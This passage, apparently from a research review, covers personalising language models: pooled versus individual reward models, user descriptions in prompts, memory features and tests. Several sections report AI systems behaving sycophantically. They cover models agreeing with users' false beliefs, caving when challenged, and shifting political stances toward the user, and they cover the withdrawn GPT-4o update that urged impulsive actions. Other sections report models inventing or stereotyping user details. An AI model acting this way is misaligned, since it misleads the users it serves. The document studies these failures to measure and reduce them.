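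The TL;DR result also shows a weakness in the definition of room. If the TL;DR raters were 90% consistent, the room would be 26 percentage points, as large as on Personal-LLM. But the majority's choice matched each rater's at least 81% of the time, so a better pooled model could close most of that gap without learning anything about individuals. A developer should therefore compare users' consistency with the best available prediction of the majority's choice, to avoid mistaking a weak reward model's errors for unmet demand for personalisation.

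Averages can also hide poor results for the people who need personalisation most. One Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted that user's choices with 35% accuracy, the personalised reward model with 57% and a separate model with 71%. The personalised reward model had the highest average accuracy, but the simpler separate model worked better for this user.

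### New users and side effects

Most of these methods need many ratings from each user, so Dong and colleagues also tested how well systems adapt to new users, using 30, 100 or 300 rated pairs per user from Personal-LLM. With 30 pairs, group preference optimisation reached 83% accuracy, close to the 85% of individual models trained on the full data. The pooled model reached 74%. Using the model of the most similar existing user gave 73%, and briefly retraining the pooled model on the new user's ratings gave 71%.

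Real users may be harder to learn from. The simulated ones never contradict themselves, and the same method did no better than guessing on P-SOUPS. Thirty ratings is also a lot to expect from an ordinary user. At the rate Google's developers rated their coding assistant, collecting thirty would take more than 5,000 turns.

Dong and colleagues warn that personalisation can reduce performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. Their initial reward model scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning in RewardBench, a standard set of tests for reward models. Training it separately for each P-SOUPS user lowered those scores to 82% and 77%. Personalising it on Personal-LLM lowered them to 88% and 83%, and personalising it on TL;DR barely changed them.

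However, their full results suggest that personalisation itself was not the main cause. A pooled model trained on the P-SOUPS data lost more, falling to 70% on safety and 58% on reasoning. The pooled model also did worse than the individual ones on Personal-LLM. Further training on ratings of style and taste seems to have eroded what the original model had learned, and contradictory ratings may have made this worse. Developers should run safety tests after both pooled and personalised training.

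### When nobody kept the raters' identities

If a dataset has several votes per pair, a developer can still calculate an upper limit on persistent disagreement without knowing who cast them. The rate at which raters disagree with themselves can't be negative, so persistent disagreement is at most twice the rate at which different raters disagree. The limit is 0.36 for a 90/10 split and 0.96 for a 60/40 split. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with each other about 27% of the time, so their average persistent disagreement was at most about 0.54. A developer can use a low limit to rule out large gains from personalisation, but can't conclude from a high limit that there is any gain to be had.

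When a file omits raters' names but records age, politics or other traits, comparing groups can miss most of what distinguishes individuals. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Much of the remaining variation came from the prompts, but adapting safety models to each person's judgments still significantly improved predictions of that person's ratings.

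When each pair has only one vote, even the split between raters is unknown. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate it by using a Llama model to judge each pair ten times. They trained a reward model to separate the two answers' scores more widely when the ten judgments agreed. To test it, they had three people estimate how ten others would divide on each of 150 pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.38 to 0.49 on the 50 pairs from datasets it had not trained on.

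This method may help a reward model express uncertainty, but it can't detect lasting differences between people. Ten samples from one model are more like ten answers from one rater than one answer from each of ten raters. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can approximate the variety of human preferences. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites research in which language models generally predicted human disagreement poorly.

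A better option is to recruit new raters to judge a sample of the old pairs twice, with an option to abstain. The developer needs to track identities only within this small study. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Their estimate doesn't include the cost of having several people judge each pair, which this study also needs.

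The new raters should resemble the eventual users and choose the answers they would want for themselves. If they are contractors applying a company's guidelines, the study may mostly measure how differently they interpret those guidelines.

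## Describing the user in the prompt

A developer who has only pooled ratings can still tell the model who is asking by describing the user in the prompt.

The argument that pooled ratings are enough depends on describing the user in the prompt. Much of the disagreement between raters may come from picturing different users. A beginner and an engineer want different explanations of an error message, but the engineer can usually tell which one would suit the beginner. If raters share such judgments, they will largely agree once the prompt describes the user, and it will matter little which rater gave which rating.

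### What a description is worth

Suppose 70% of users want a technical answer and 30% want a plain one. Each user values the preferred kind two points higher, and so chooses it 88% of the time. If nothing in the prompt indicates the user's type, the technical answer wins 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or 65%, of comparisons. If β is 1 and the starting policy gives both kinds equally often, the tuned policy also gives every user the technical answer about 65% of the time, so users who want a plain answer get one only about 35% of the time.

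Now suppose each prompt says which kind of user is asking, and the ratings follow that description. The reward for the technical answer is then two points higher than for the plain answer on some prompts and two points lower on the others. After the same training, each user gets the kind of answer they prefer about 88% of the time, up from an average of 56% across all users without the descriptions, although the developer still has no record of who rated what.

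Describing the user's type in the prompt also changes the effect of stronger tuning. At β = 0.1, the minority almost never gets what it wants when the type is hidden, as in the 60/40 population, but both groups nearly always get what they want when it is described.

These gains depend on accurate descriptions. If 30% of descriptions name the wrong type of user and the policy responds as if they were all correct, users who want technical answers get them 65% of the time, the same as with no description. If more than 30% are wrong, these users, who are the majority, would be better off with no description.

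### Misreading the user and misjudging the answer

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, separate these two sources of error. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers to a prompt, and Δ̂ the reward model's estimate of it. Let z stand for a possible context, such as "the user wants a plain answer". The probability of each context given the prompt is p(z), and the model's estimate of that probability is p̂(z). Then

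|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| · |p(z) − p̂(z)|

where Δ_z and Δ̂_z are the true and estimated differences within context z. The first sum is the error in judging which answer suits a known context. The second is the error in working out the context, weighted by how much the context matters. The proof adds and subtracts the same term, Σ p(z) · Δ̂_z, and applies the triangle inequality.

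For example, a user might ask for a plain answer, which makes the technical one worth two points less to them. A reward model might score the answers correctly for both types of user but still assign a 70% chance that this user wants the technical one, despite the request. It would then estimate the technical answer's advantage as 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2, or +0.8, when the correct value is −2. The whole error of 2.8 comes from the second sum. Mistaking a nurse for a doctor, by contrast, causes no error if both like the same answer.

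The bound assumes that an answer's score without context is the average of its scores across contexts. Ordinary pooled training doesn't guarantee this, because it follows the Borda count. A developer also can't remove all the error by making descriptions more specific. A description that named the preferred answer would make judging trivial, but working it out would be as hard as writing the answer.

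### Pairs whose order reverses

To test whether reward models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write prompts with two answers and two contexts. Each context favours a different answer, so a model that ignores the context can score no higher than 50%. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history and the other covers the effect on the food industry, so the better one depends on whether the essay is for a nutrition class or a business competition.

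The context in the dataset is either a criterion (a sentence about what the answer should do) or a scenario that explains why the person is asking. The researchers also invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose the answer each user would prefer. The table shows how often each model picked the right answer.

| | Criterion | Scenario | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 87.6% | 77.3% | 74.6% |
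| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 73.8% |
| Mistral RM, further trained on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% | 80.3% |
| People (100 samples) | 97% | 95% | Not tested |

UltraRM and Mistral RM are ordinary reward models, not specially trained to use context, yet they changed their choices to fit it most of the time. This supports the case for pooled ratings. The human checkers' high accuracy also supports it, although Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that they made the right answer rather easy to spot for anyone who knew the context.

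The models did worse when the context conflicted with what people generally like. In another test, the criterion told the model to rate bad answers higher, so a model that followed it would have disagreed with most of the human choices in the data. UltraRM's ratings still matched 72% of the choices in a sample from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers to their own questions. Few users want bad answers, but someone with unusual tastes may face a milder version of the same problem.

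The Chatbot Arena data also shows that a model can guess little about the user from the question alone. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two answers, the further-trained reward model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but that figure is inflated because the context could reveal the choice.

A few of a user's past choices may be a better source for the description. Pitis and colleagues gave GPT-4 some of the comparisons labelled for each invented profile and asked it to reconstruct the profile. With no description, the reward model predicted the profile's other choices 52.8% of the time. Descriptions based on 2, 8 and 32 comparisons raised this to 63.7%, 69.6% and 76.2%, compared with 80.3% for the true profile. Pitis and colleagues conclude that 16 to 32 comparisons recover most of the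 benefit. Real people may be harder to summarise, because in this test the same model both made the choices and interpreted them. The method also needs ratings from the user, but only to write the description, not to train the reward model.

### How far raters agree about a described user

The human checkers in that experiment chose between answers written for different purposes. People also readily agree on whether a known preference matters in a given situation. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when to use stored preferences, two annotators judged 400 situations and agreed on 99.25% of them.

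Agreement is much lower when both answers are reasonable attempts to help the same person. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) took vague questions from existing benchmarks and added follow-up questions with answers. The context added to "Is coffee good for you?" might be that the user has hypertension. Three people judged each pair of answers, with or without this context.

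Without the context, an average of 66–71% of raters sided with the majority, depending on which two models wrote the answers. When both the models and the raters saw the context, the figure was 74–76%. The increase was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of models. Even the higher figure is unimpressive, since three raters who chose randomly between two answers would score 75%, or 63% if they also chose "tie" a third of the time.

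The context still affected which model raters preferred. Without it, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the models and the raters had it, the raters preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. Agreement was also higher, at 77–83%, when one answer met more of the user's requirements.

A description therefore helps raters agree on what kind of answer a person needs, but much less on which of two suitable answers is better. Two explanations written for a beginner can still differ in tone, length and choice of examples. Malaviya and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so we can't tell from their data how much of the remaining disagreement comes from lasting differences in taste.

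### Whose questions the raters judged

Even when raters agree about a described person, they can all be wrong. As in the college-admissions example, people who judge a stranger's prompt can only guess what the stranger wants, whereas people who judge answers to their own questions know. (Stereotypes can enter the ratings through such guesses.)

Like InstructGPT's contractors, the volunteers behind OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations, mostly judged answers to strangers' prompts. According to *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), at least three volunteers evaluated each message, and a voting method called Ranked Pairs merged their rankings. In PRISM and Chatbot Arena, people judge answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment contains both kinds of rating. Its 3,603 annotators began with set prompts and then wrote their own, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*,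 so researchers can compare the two from the same people.

Several studies suggest that the difference matters. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotions writers reported with those outsiders inferred from their texts, and found that both human annotators and language models often misread the writers. Human annotators did better when they were demographically similar to the writer, but telling a language model the writer's demographics helped only slightly. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), people inferring a described person's preferences also often chose wrongly. In the summarisation experiment from *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), outside annotators and the people who had used the models judged them differently.

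None of these studies trained a reward model on each kind of rating and compared the two, so the size of the effect on personalisation is unknown. Still, they suggest that developers should prefer ratings from people who asked the questions themselves, even if those ratings are later pooled.

### Whether training makes models harder to steer

A reward model that understands descriptions is of little use if the policy ignores them. Steerability is how far a model changes its output to fit information in the prompt. Early open models had little of it, which Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, attributed to training with one generic system message, such as "You are a helpful assistant". (A system message is text placed before the conversation to set the model's behaviour.)

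To fix this, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write three system messages describing different values for each of about 66,000 instructions, and an answer to suit each message. They used these 197,000 examples to train Janus, a model with 7 billion parameters. Given system messages it had not seen in training, Janus matched or beat GPT-4 in 66% of comparisons by human judges. The models it was compared with are now obsolete, but the project was early evidence that one model could follow many different stated tastes. However, Janus learned from written answers rather than pooled ratings, and the judges followed scoring rubrics instead of their own preferences.

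The main evidence against relying on prompts comes from *Spectrum Tuning*, by Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025). They gave models a few examples of how one person had answered survey questions, rated texts or chosen between chatbot answers, then asked them to predict that person's next answer. Other tasks required the models to adapt to an unfamiliar pattern of numbers. The researchers compared the pretrained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B with the developers' instruction-tuned versions.

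Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. It made no significant difference in most of the others. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, the tuned models used examples about as well as the pretrained ones or better, so the damage was mostly limited to tasks where the model has to set aside its usual answer and adapt to new information.

The size of the effect depends on the measure. Gemma's accuracy in predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% after tuning. But the typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%, according to the reported losses. The tuned model guessed almost as well as before but was far too sure of its guesses, so it gave too little probability to other answers.

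Two of the seven improvements were in predicting individuals' chatbot preferences, the task closest to personalising a chatbot. However, results for this kind of task were mixed. On Chatbot Arena choices, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.6% for Gemma but fell from 52.0% to 46.3% for Qwen.

These results cannot show that pooled ratings caused the damage, because the released models went through all of post-training, which includes much more than RLHF. The models have 8 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The tests also used examples of a person's behaviour, which may be harder for a model to use than a plain statement such as "I prefer short answers".

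Sorensen and colleagues also avoided most of the damage by training the pretrained models on a large collection of similar tasks. The resulting models matched or beat the pretrained models in 13 of 15 accuracy comparisons on new tasks. Much of that collection groups each person's answers together, so a developer may need some records that keep people's identities to train a model that adapts well, even if none of those records come from the model's eventual users.

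### How well current models follow preferences

Tests published in 2026 include much stronger models. Many of these tests build on PrefEval, a 2025 benchmark with 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions. According to *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026), PrefEval inserts unrelated conversations after a user reveals a preference and before the question that tests it.

Current models can follow preferences almost perfectly when the prompt spells them out, but ordinary wording can cause errors. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested models on 360 tasks that depend on a user's preferences. GPT-6 Astra got 65.6% right with the original wording and 98.9% when the prompt gave the requirements in an explicit, structured list. Claude Sonnet 5 improved only from 94.2% to 97.2%, so the effect of wording varies greatly between models.

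Models have more trouble with preferences that users only hint at. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) created 100 synthetic users for *Towards Natural Personalization*, who reveal preferences in four ways, from direct statements to remarks scattered over several conversations. Scores for open-ended answers fell as the hints became less direct and the conversation history grew longer. For histories of up to about 142,000 tokens, adding one sentence reminding the model to consider the user's past preferences helped the GPT-5 models about as much as searching the history for relevant passages. Some failures therefore came from the model not using information it could find. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), versions of GPT-5 reached only 40–55% accuracy on preferences that users had implied but never stated.

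Remembered preferences can also go out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates six months of conversations with each of 360 users. In one case, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. The model must choose the answer that suits the user now from five options, one of which reflects the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time.

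Searching the conversation history made the results worse, because a conversation about a new job may never mention how the user likes to receive advice. Even when given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58%. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five other models had got wrong without the history. Changed preferences also make up 59% of the questions, probably far more than an assistant would meet in practice. When Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks, only 17.5% of life events came with large changes in several of the preferences that people had expected those events to affect. An assistant that keeps to an earlier preference after such an event will therefore often be right,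 but it would do better to ask than to assume that the preference has changed or stayed the same.

Asking questions can also uncover preferences the user has never mentioned. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, had models question a simulated user before answering. Success ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences. One model needed three questions to discover that a visitor to Mumbai avoided spicy food, while another, which asked about regions and festivals, needed five. The models tested were small and are now old, so stronger ones may ask better questions.

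The most realistic test of inferred preferences uses records of daily life. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 28 to 44 days of logs from 42 people, who also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and tested how well 54 models could predict those answers. With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The full log raised this to 47.2%, and a written profile added another 3.5 points. The best result from the log alone was 55.0%. GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2%, but only when it also had a vague summary drawn from the person's own survey answers.

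Zhang and colleagues conclude that behaviour reveals more than a profile does. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because they always added the profile after the log, and it may have repeated much of what the log contained. About half the logged events were synthetic, and some contained planted clues to the person's preferences. Removing the synthetic events lowered log-based accuracy by 2 to 11 points in the four models they checked.

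### What memory features do

Deployed assistants already add descriptions of the user to the prompt. According to *PersistBench* (2026), assistants' memories usually consist of facts and preferences extracted from earlier chats. The benchmark places these memories in the system prompt, which it describes as current practice. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also treats a plain list of memories in the prompt as the standard production design. Personality settings and custom instructions can work the same way, by adding text about the tone or style the user wants. None of this requires retraining the model or collecting the user's ratings.

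The main difficulty is knowing when to use a memory. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests whether assistants make this decision well, and PersistBench includes 200 cases in which memories from one part of a user's life may intrude on an unrelated question. (Memories can also encourage sycophancy.)

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants which of two answers they would rather receive to questions they had recently asked ChatGPT. One answer was generated with relevant memories of the participant and the other without. After quality checks, the study had 821 judgments from 87 people. The results depended on how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories.

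| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memories | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories (48% to 37%) and GPT-5.2's answers with memories (44% to 35%), but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without them (60% to 31%). The value of a description therefore depends on how the model uses it. The study used only the 15 questions per person, out of about 100, for which memories changed the answer most, so the results don't show how memories affect the answer to an average question.

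The study also provides some of the best evidence that pooled ratings can help with personalisation. The researchers trained a reward model on the participants' clear preferences, giving it the question, the memories and both answers. When tested on people whose ratings were not used in training, it predicted 72.8% of their choices, while always picking the answer without memories would have predicted 55.0%. For comparison, when ten participants repeated some of their judgments three days later, they stuck with 74% of their strong preferences.

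However, much of this accuracy came from general taste. A version that used only features of the answers, such as length, headings and overall quality, reached 67.0%. Adding features about the memories, such as their relevance and whether they justified the answer's assumptions about the user, supplied the remaining 5.8 points.

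## Separating useful tailoring from agreement and stereotyping

Describing the user in the prompt can make answers more suitable, but it can also reveal what the user believes. Raters sometimes favour answers that agree with the person asking, so pooled ratings can teach a model to confirm those beliefs. This becomes sycophancy when the model gives a less accurate answer in order to agree.

Given a description of a user, a model may also stereotype them by filling in missing details with what is typical of a group. Sycophantic and stereotyped answers both vary from user to user, so a test that only checks whether answers change will count both kinds as personalisation.

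### Early evidence of sycophancy

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions from users who introduced themselves as holding certain views on topics such as politics or philosophy. Models trained with RLHF tended to choose answers that matched those views. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found similar behaviour when they gave five assistants more ordinary requests. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

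To see whether ratings encouraged agreement with the user, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset using 23 features. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's beliefs. This was consistently one of the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability that raters chose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

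The reward model used to train Claude 2 was itself trained partly on the same data. It scored persuasive agreement with a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time. When a request for truthful answers was added to the conversation, it selected less sycophantic answers.

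Reinforcement learning with this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy. But the language model was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed too.

### When tuning makes a behaviour more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when tuning increases agreement. Let g measure any behaviour in an answer, such as 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. In the exact solution, tuning multiplies each answer's starting probability by w = exp(r/β) and divides by the average of w. Therefore

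average of g after tuning = average of (g · w) / average of w

where both averages on the right are over the starting model's answers to the prompt. Subtracting the starting average of g gives

change in g = [average of (g · w) − average of g × average of w] / average of w

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of g and w, which is positive when they tend to be high together. Because the average of w is always positive, tuning makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with exponentiated reward among the starting model's answers.

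For example, suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can, which is false. The starting model agrees 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreeing answers 1 and corrections 0. With β at 1, the covariance is 0.27 and the average of w is 1.34, so agreement rises by about 20 percentage points, to 40%. If the starting model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same tuning would have raised agreement to 2.7%.

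The condition is simpler when tuning is light (β is large). Then w is approximately 1 + r/β, and g changes by approximately the covariance of g and r, divided by β. Light tuning therefore increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

Stronger tuning can have the opposite effect, because the exponential gives great weight to rare high scores. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, which explains the point very well, scores 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3. If the starting model agrees half the time, tuning with β at 2 raises agreement to 55%, but stronger tuning, with β at 0.5, lowers it to 15%.

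The same identity applies to useful tailoring. Let g be 1 when an answer uses plain language, and suppose the prompt says the user is a beginner. If plain answers score one point higher on such prompts, and the starting model writes them 20% of the time, tuning with β at 1 raises this to 40%, as it did for agreement. Making the policy less responsive to everything users reveal about themselves would therefore reduce useful tailoring along with sycophancy. To reduce sycophancy alone, a developer has to change which responses earn a high reward.

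### How rater bias enters the reward

Shapira and colleagues show that when raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds that a rater chooses an agreeing answer over a correction. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of the sigmoid function. Light tuning increases agreement when this average is positive.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are about −0.1. Pooled ratings rarely fit the formula perfectly, but a large enough bias towards agreement still produces a positive gap in average reward.

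Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions. If so, developers face a trade-off, because these raters know what they want but may also reward a model for confirming their mistakes.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the preference for agreement in three datasets. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user's claims. The figures below show how often the preferred answer agreed more than the alternative, minus how often it agreed less.

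| Type of claim | Anthropic dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is appropriate, since a good answer should agree with a valid claim. This weakens the explanation that raters just like flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for agreeing with valid claims may learn to agree more generally. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own questions, fits the conjecture about own-question ratings but doesn't establish it, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions.

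### Measuring and correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's suggested answer or a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that put accuracy first, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This proportion was similar across three reward models ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

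They then had another model answer each prompt several times and kept the highest-scoring answer. With more answers per prompt, agreement rose on prompts where the reward model gave it higher scores and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

The 30–40% figure may be too high or too low. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so the reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging or confident style. The prompts also include questions such as "What is your favorite color?", where agreeing with the user does no harm.

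As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing such answers is

λ = max(0, β · ln(m1 / m0))

where m1 is the average of exp(r/β) for agreeing answers and m0 is the average for corrections. In the muscle example, λ is 1, which cancels the reward for agreeing and keeps agreement at 20%. The penalty doesn't touch the reward for giving beginners plain answers. Of all the policies that agree no more than the starting model, the result is the one closest to the ordinary tuned policy, as measured by KL divergence.

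Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so a developer would probably use one value for all of them. The developer would also need to detect false beliefs and agreement reliably, which is hard when an answer agrees through selective framing. The penalty does not change any sycophancy already in the starting model. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

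### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI, the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company believes that the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw some cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

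This could happen as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose corrections score one point higher than agreement on the main signal, but two points lower on users' clicks. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, corrections score 0.4 points higher overall. If its weight falls to 60%, agreement scores 0.2 points higher, and light tuning starts to make agreement more common.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had responded well. Their response was weak evidence, because the trial relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded.

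OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt two days later to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

### Agreement in newer models

User profiles still increase sycophancy in many newer models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular synthetic user, and gave them to 14 models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user increased such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A different user's profile had little effect, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.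 The increase was also smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, though not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model is poor at building profiles from conversations.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studies "ideological mimicry", where a model's political stance shifts towards the user's. The researchers tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They took the baseline questions from national election surveys and placed every answer on a five-point scale.

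One experiment kept the questions fixed and changed only a biography of the user, combining ideology, race, gender, age and education in 2,700 ways. The answers of all eight models in this analysis moved towards the user's stated ideology. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The other traits had small and inconsistent effects.

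The wording of a question could also reveal a user's politics. Replacing terms such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" led open-weight models to switch the side they supported in 16.9% of paired questions, and closed models in 4.2%.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference tuning, so they can't tell whether pooled ratings caused the mimicry. Policy questions have no factually correct answer, and one could defend the shifts as respect for users' values. But a model that takes a user's side without saying so serves them poorly if they want to think an issue through.

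### Filling in the rest of the user

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) studied stereotyping with personas that combine a group and an opinion. They called a persona incongruous if members of the group are less likely than others to hold the opinion, as with a liberal who supports higher military spending. Seven models wrote statements for each persona, and GPT-4 judged whether the statements supported the persona's opinion.

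Steerability was 9.7 percentage points lower for incongruous personas. The gap was largest for political personas, where average steerability fell from 92.5% to 75.9%. Models sometimes wrote the group's usual opinion when the prompt stated the opposite. Real people often differ from their group in this way. Liu and colleagues found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side.

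Those models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now old, but newer ones also rely on group averages. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict how 1,000 people had answered the World Values Survey. Adding demographic profiles improved the match for five models. But with Qwen2.5-72B, the predictions for 83% of people were closer to the middle of their demographic group than their own answers were, and with GPT-5.1 the figure was 81%. When answers from random members of the same group replaced the predictions, it was about 50%.

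The models' reasoning may still have been sound, because predicting a group's typical answers is often the best you can do when you know only someone's age, education and region. The mistake is to treat that guess as knowledge about the person.

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profiles with conversations that gradually revealed the same kinds of traits. This reduced the pull towards the group, to 32% for GPT-5.1. They regard this as better preserving individuality, but GPT-5.1's predictions matched people's answers less well with the conversations than with no information at all.

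Models also invent details that no stereotype would suggest. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a user and asked for personalised writing, such as a dating profile or a description of the user's apartment. On average, 41.6% of the models' claims about the user went beyond the evidence. The study's judge classed 10.5% of all claims as stereotypes and 31.1% as fabrications. The overall share of unsupported claims was 27% for choosing a gift but 59% for describing the apartment, a task that almost forces a model to invent things. These guesses can do more harm if an assistant saves them in its memory, because it may later treat them as facts.

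In tests of speech models, *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that stating the speaker's demographics improved personalisation when the user asked for it, but also increased stereotyping.

### A working test

Users should decide an answer's tone, level and goal, but not its facts. A tester can check this by keeping a factual question fixed, varying the user description and seeing which parts of the answer change. The table shows how this might work for the question about muscle and fat.

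| Added to the question | What may reasonably change | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm new to exercise" or "I teach physiology" | Vocabulary, depth and examples | The beginner gets a different conclusion or loses an important fact |
| "I think it can" or "I think it can't" | How the answer addresses the belief | The conclusion follows the belief |
| The user's age, gender or politics | Little or nothing | The conclusion changes, or the answer assumes unstated tastes |
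| An irrelevant detail of similar length | Nothing | Accuracy changes, which suggests that extra text alone affects the model |

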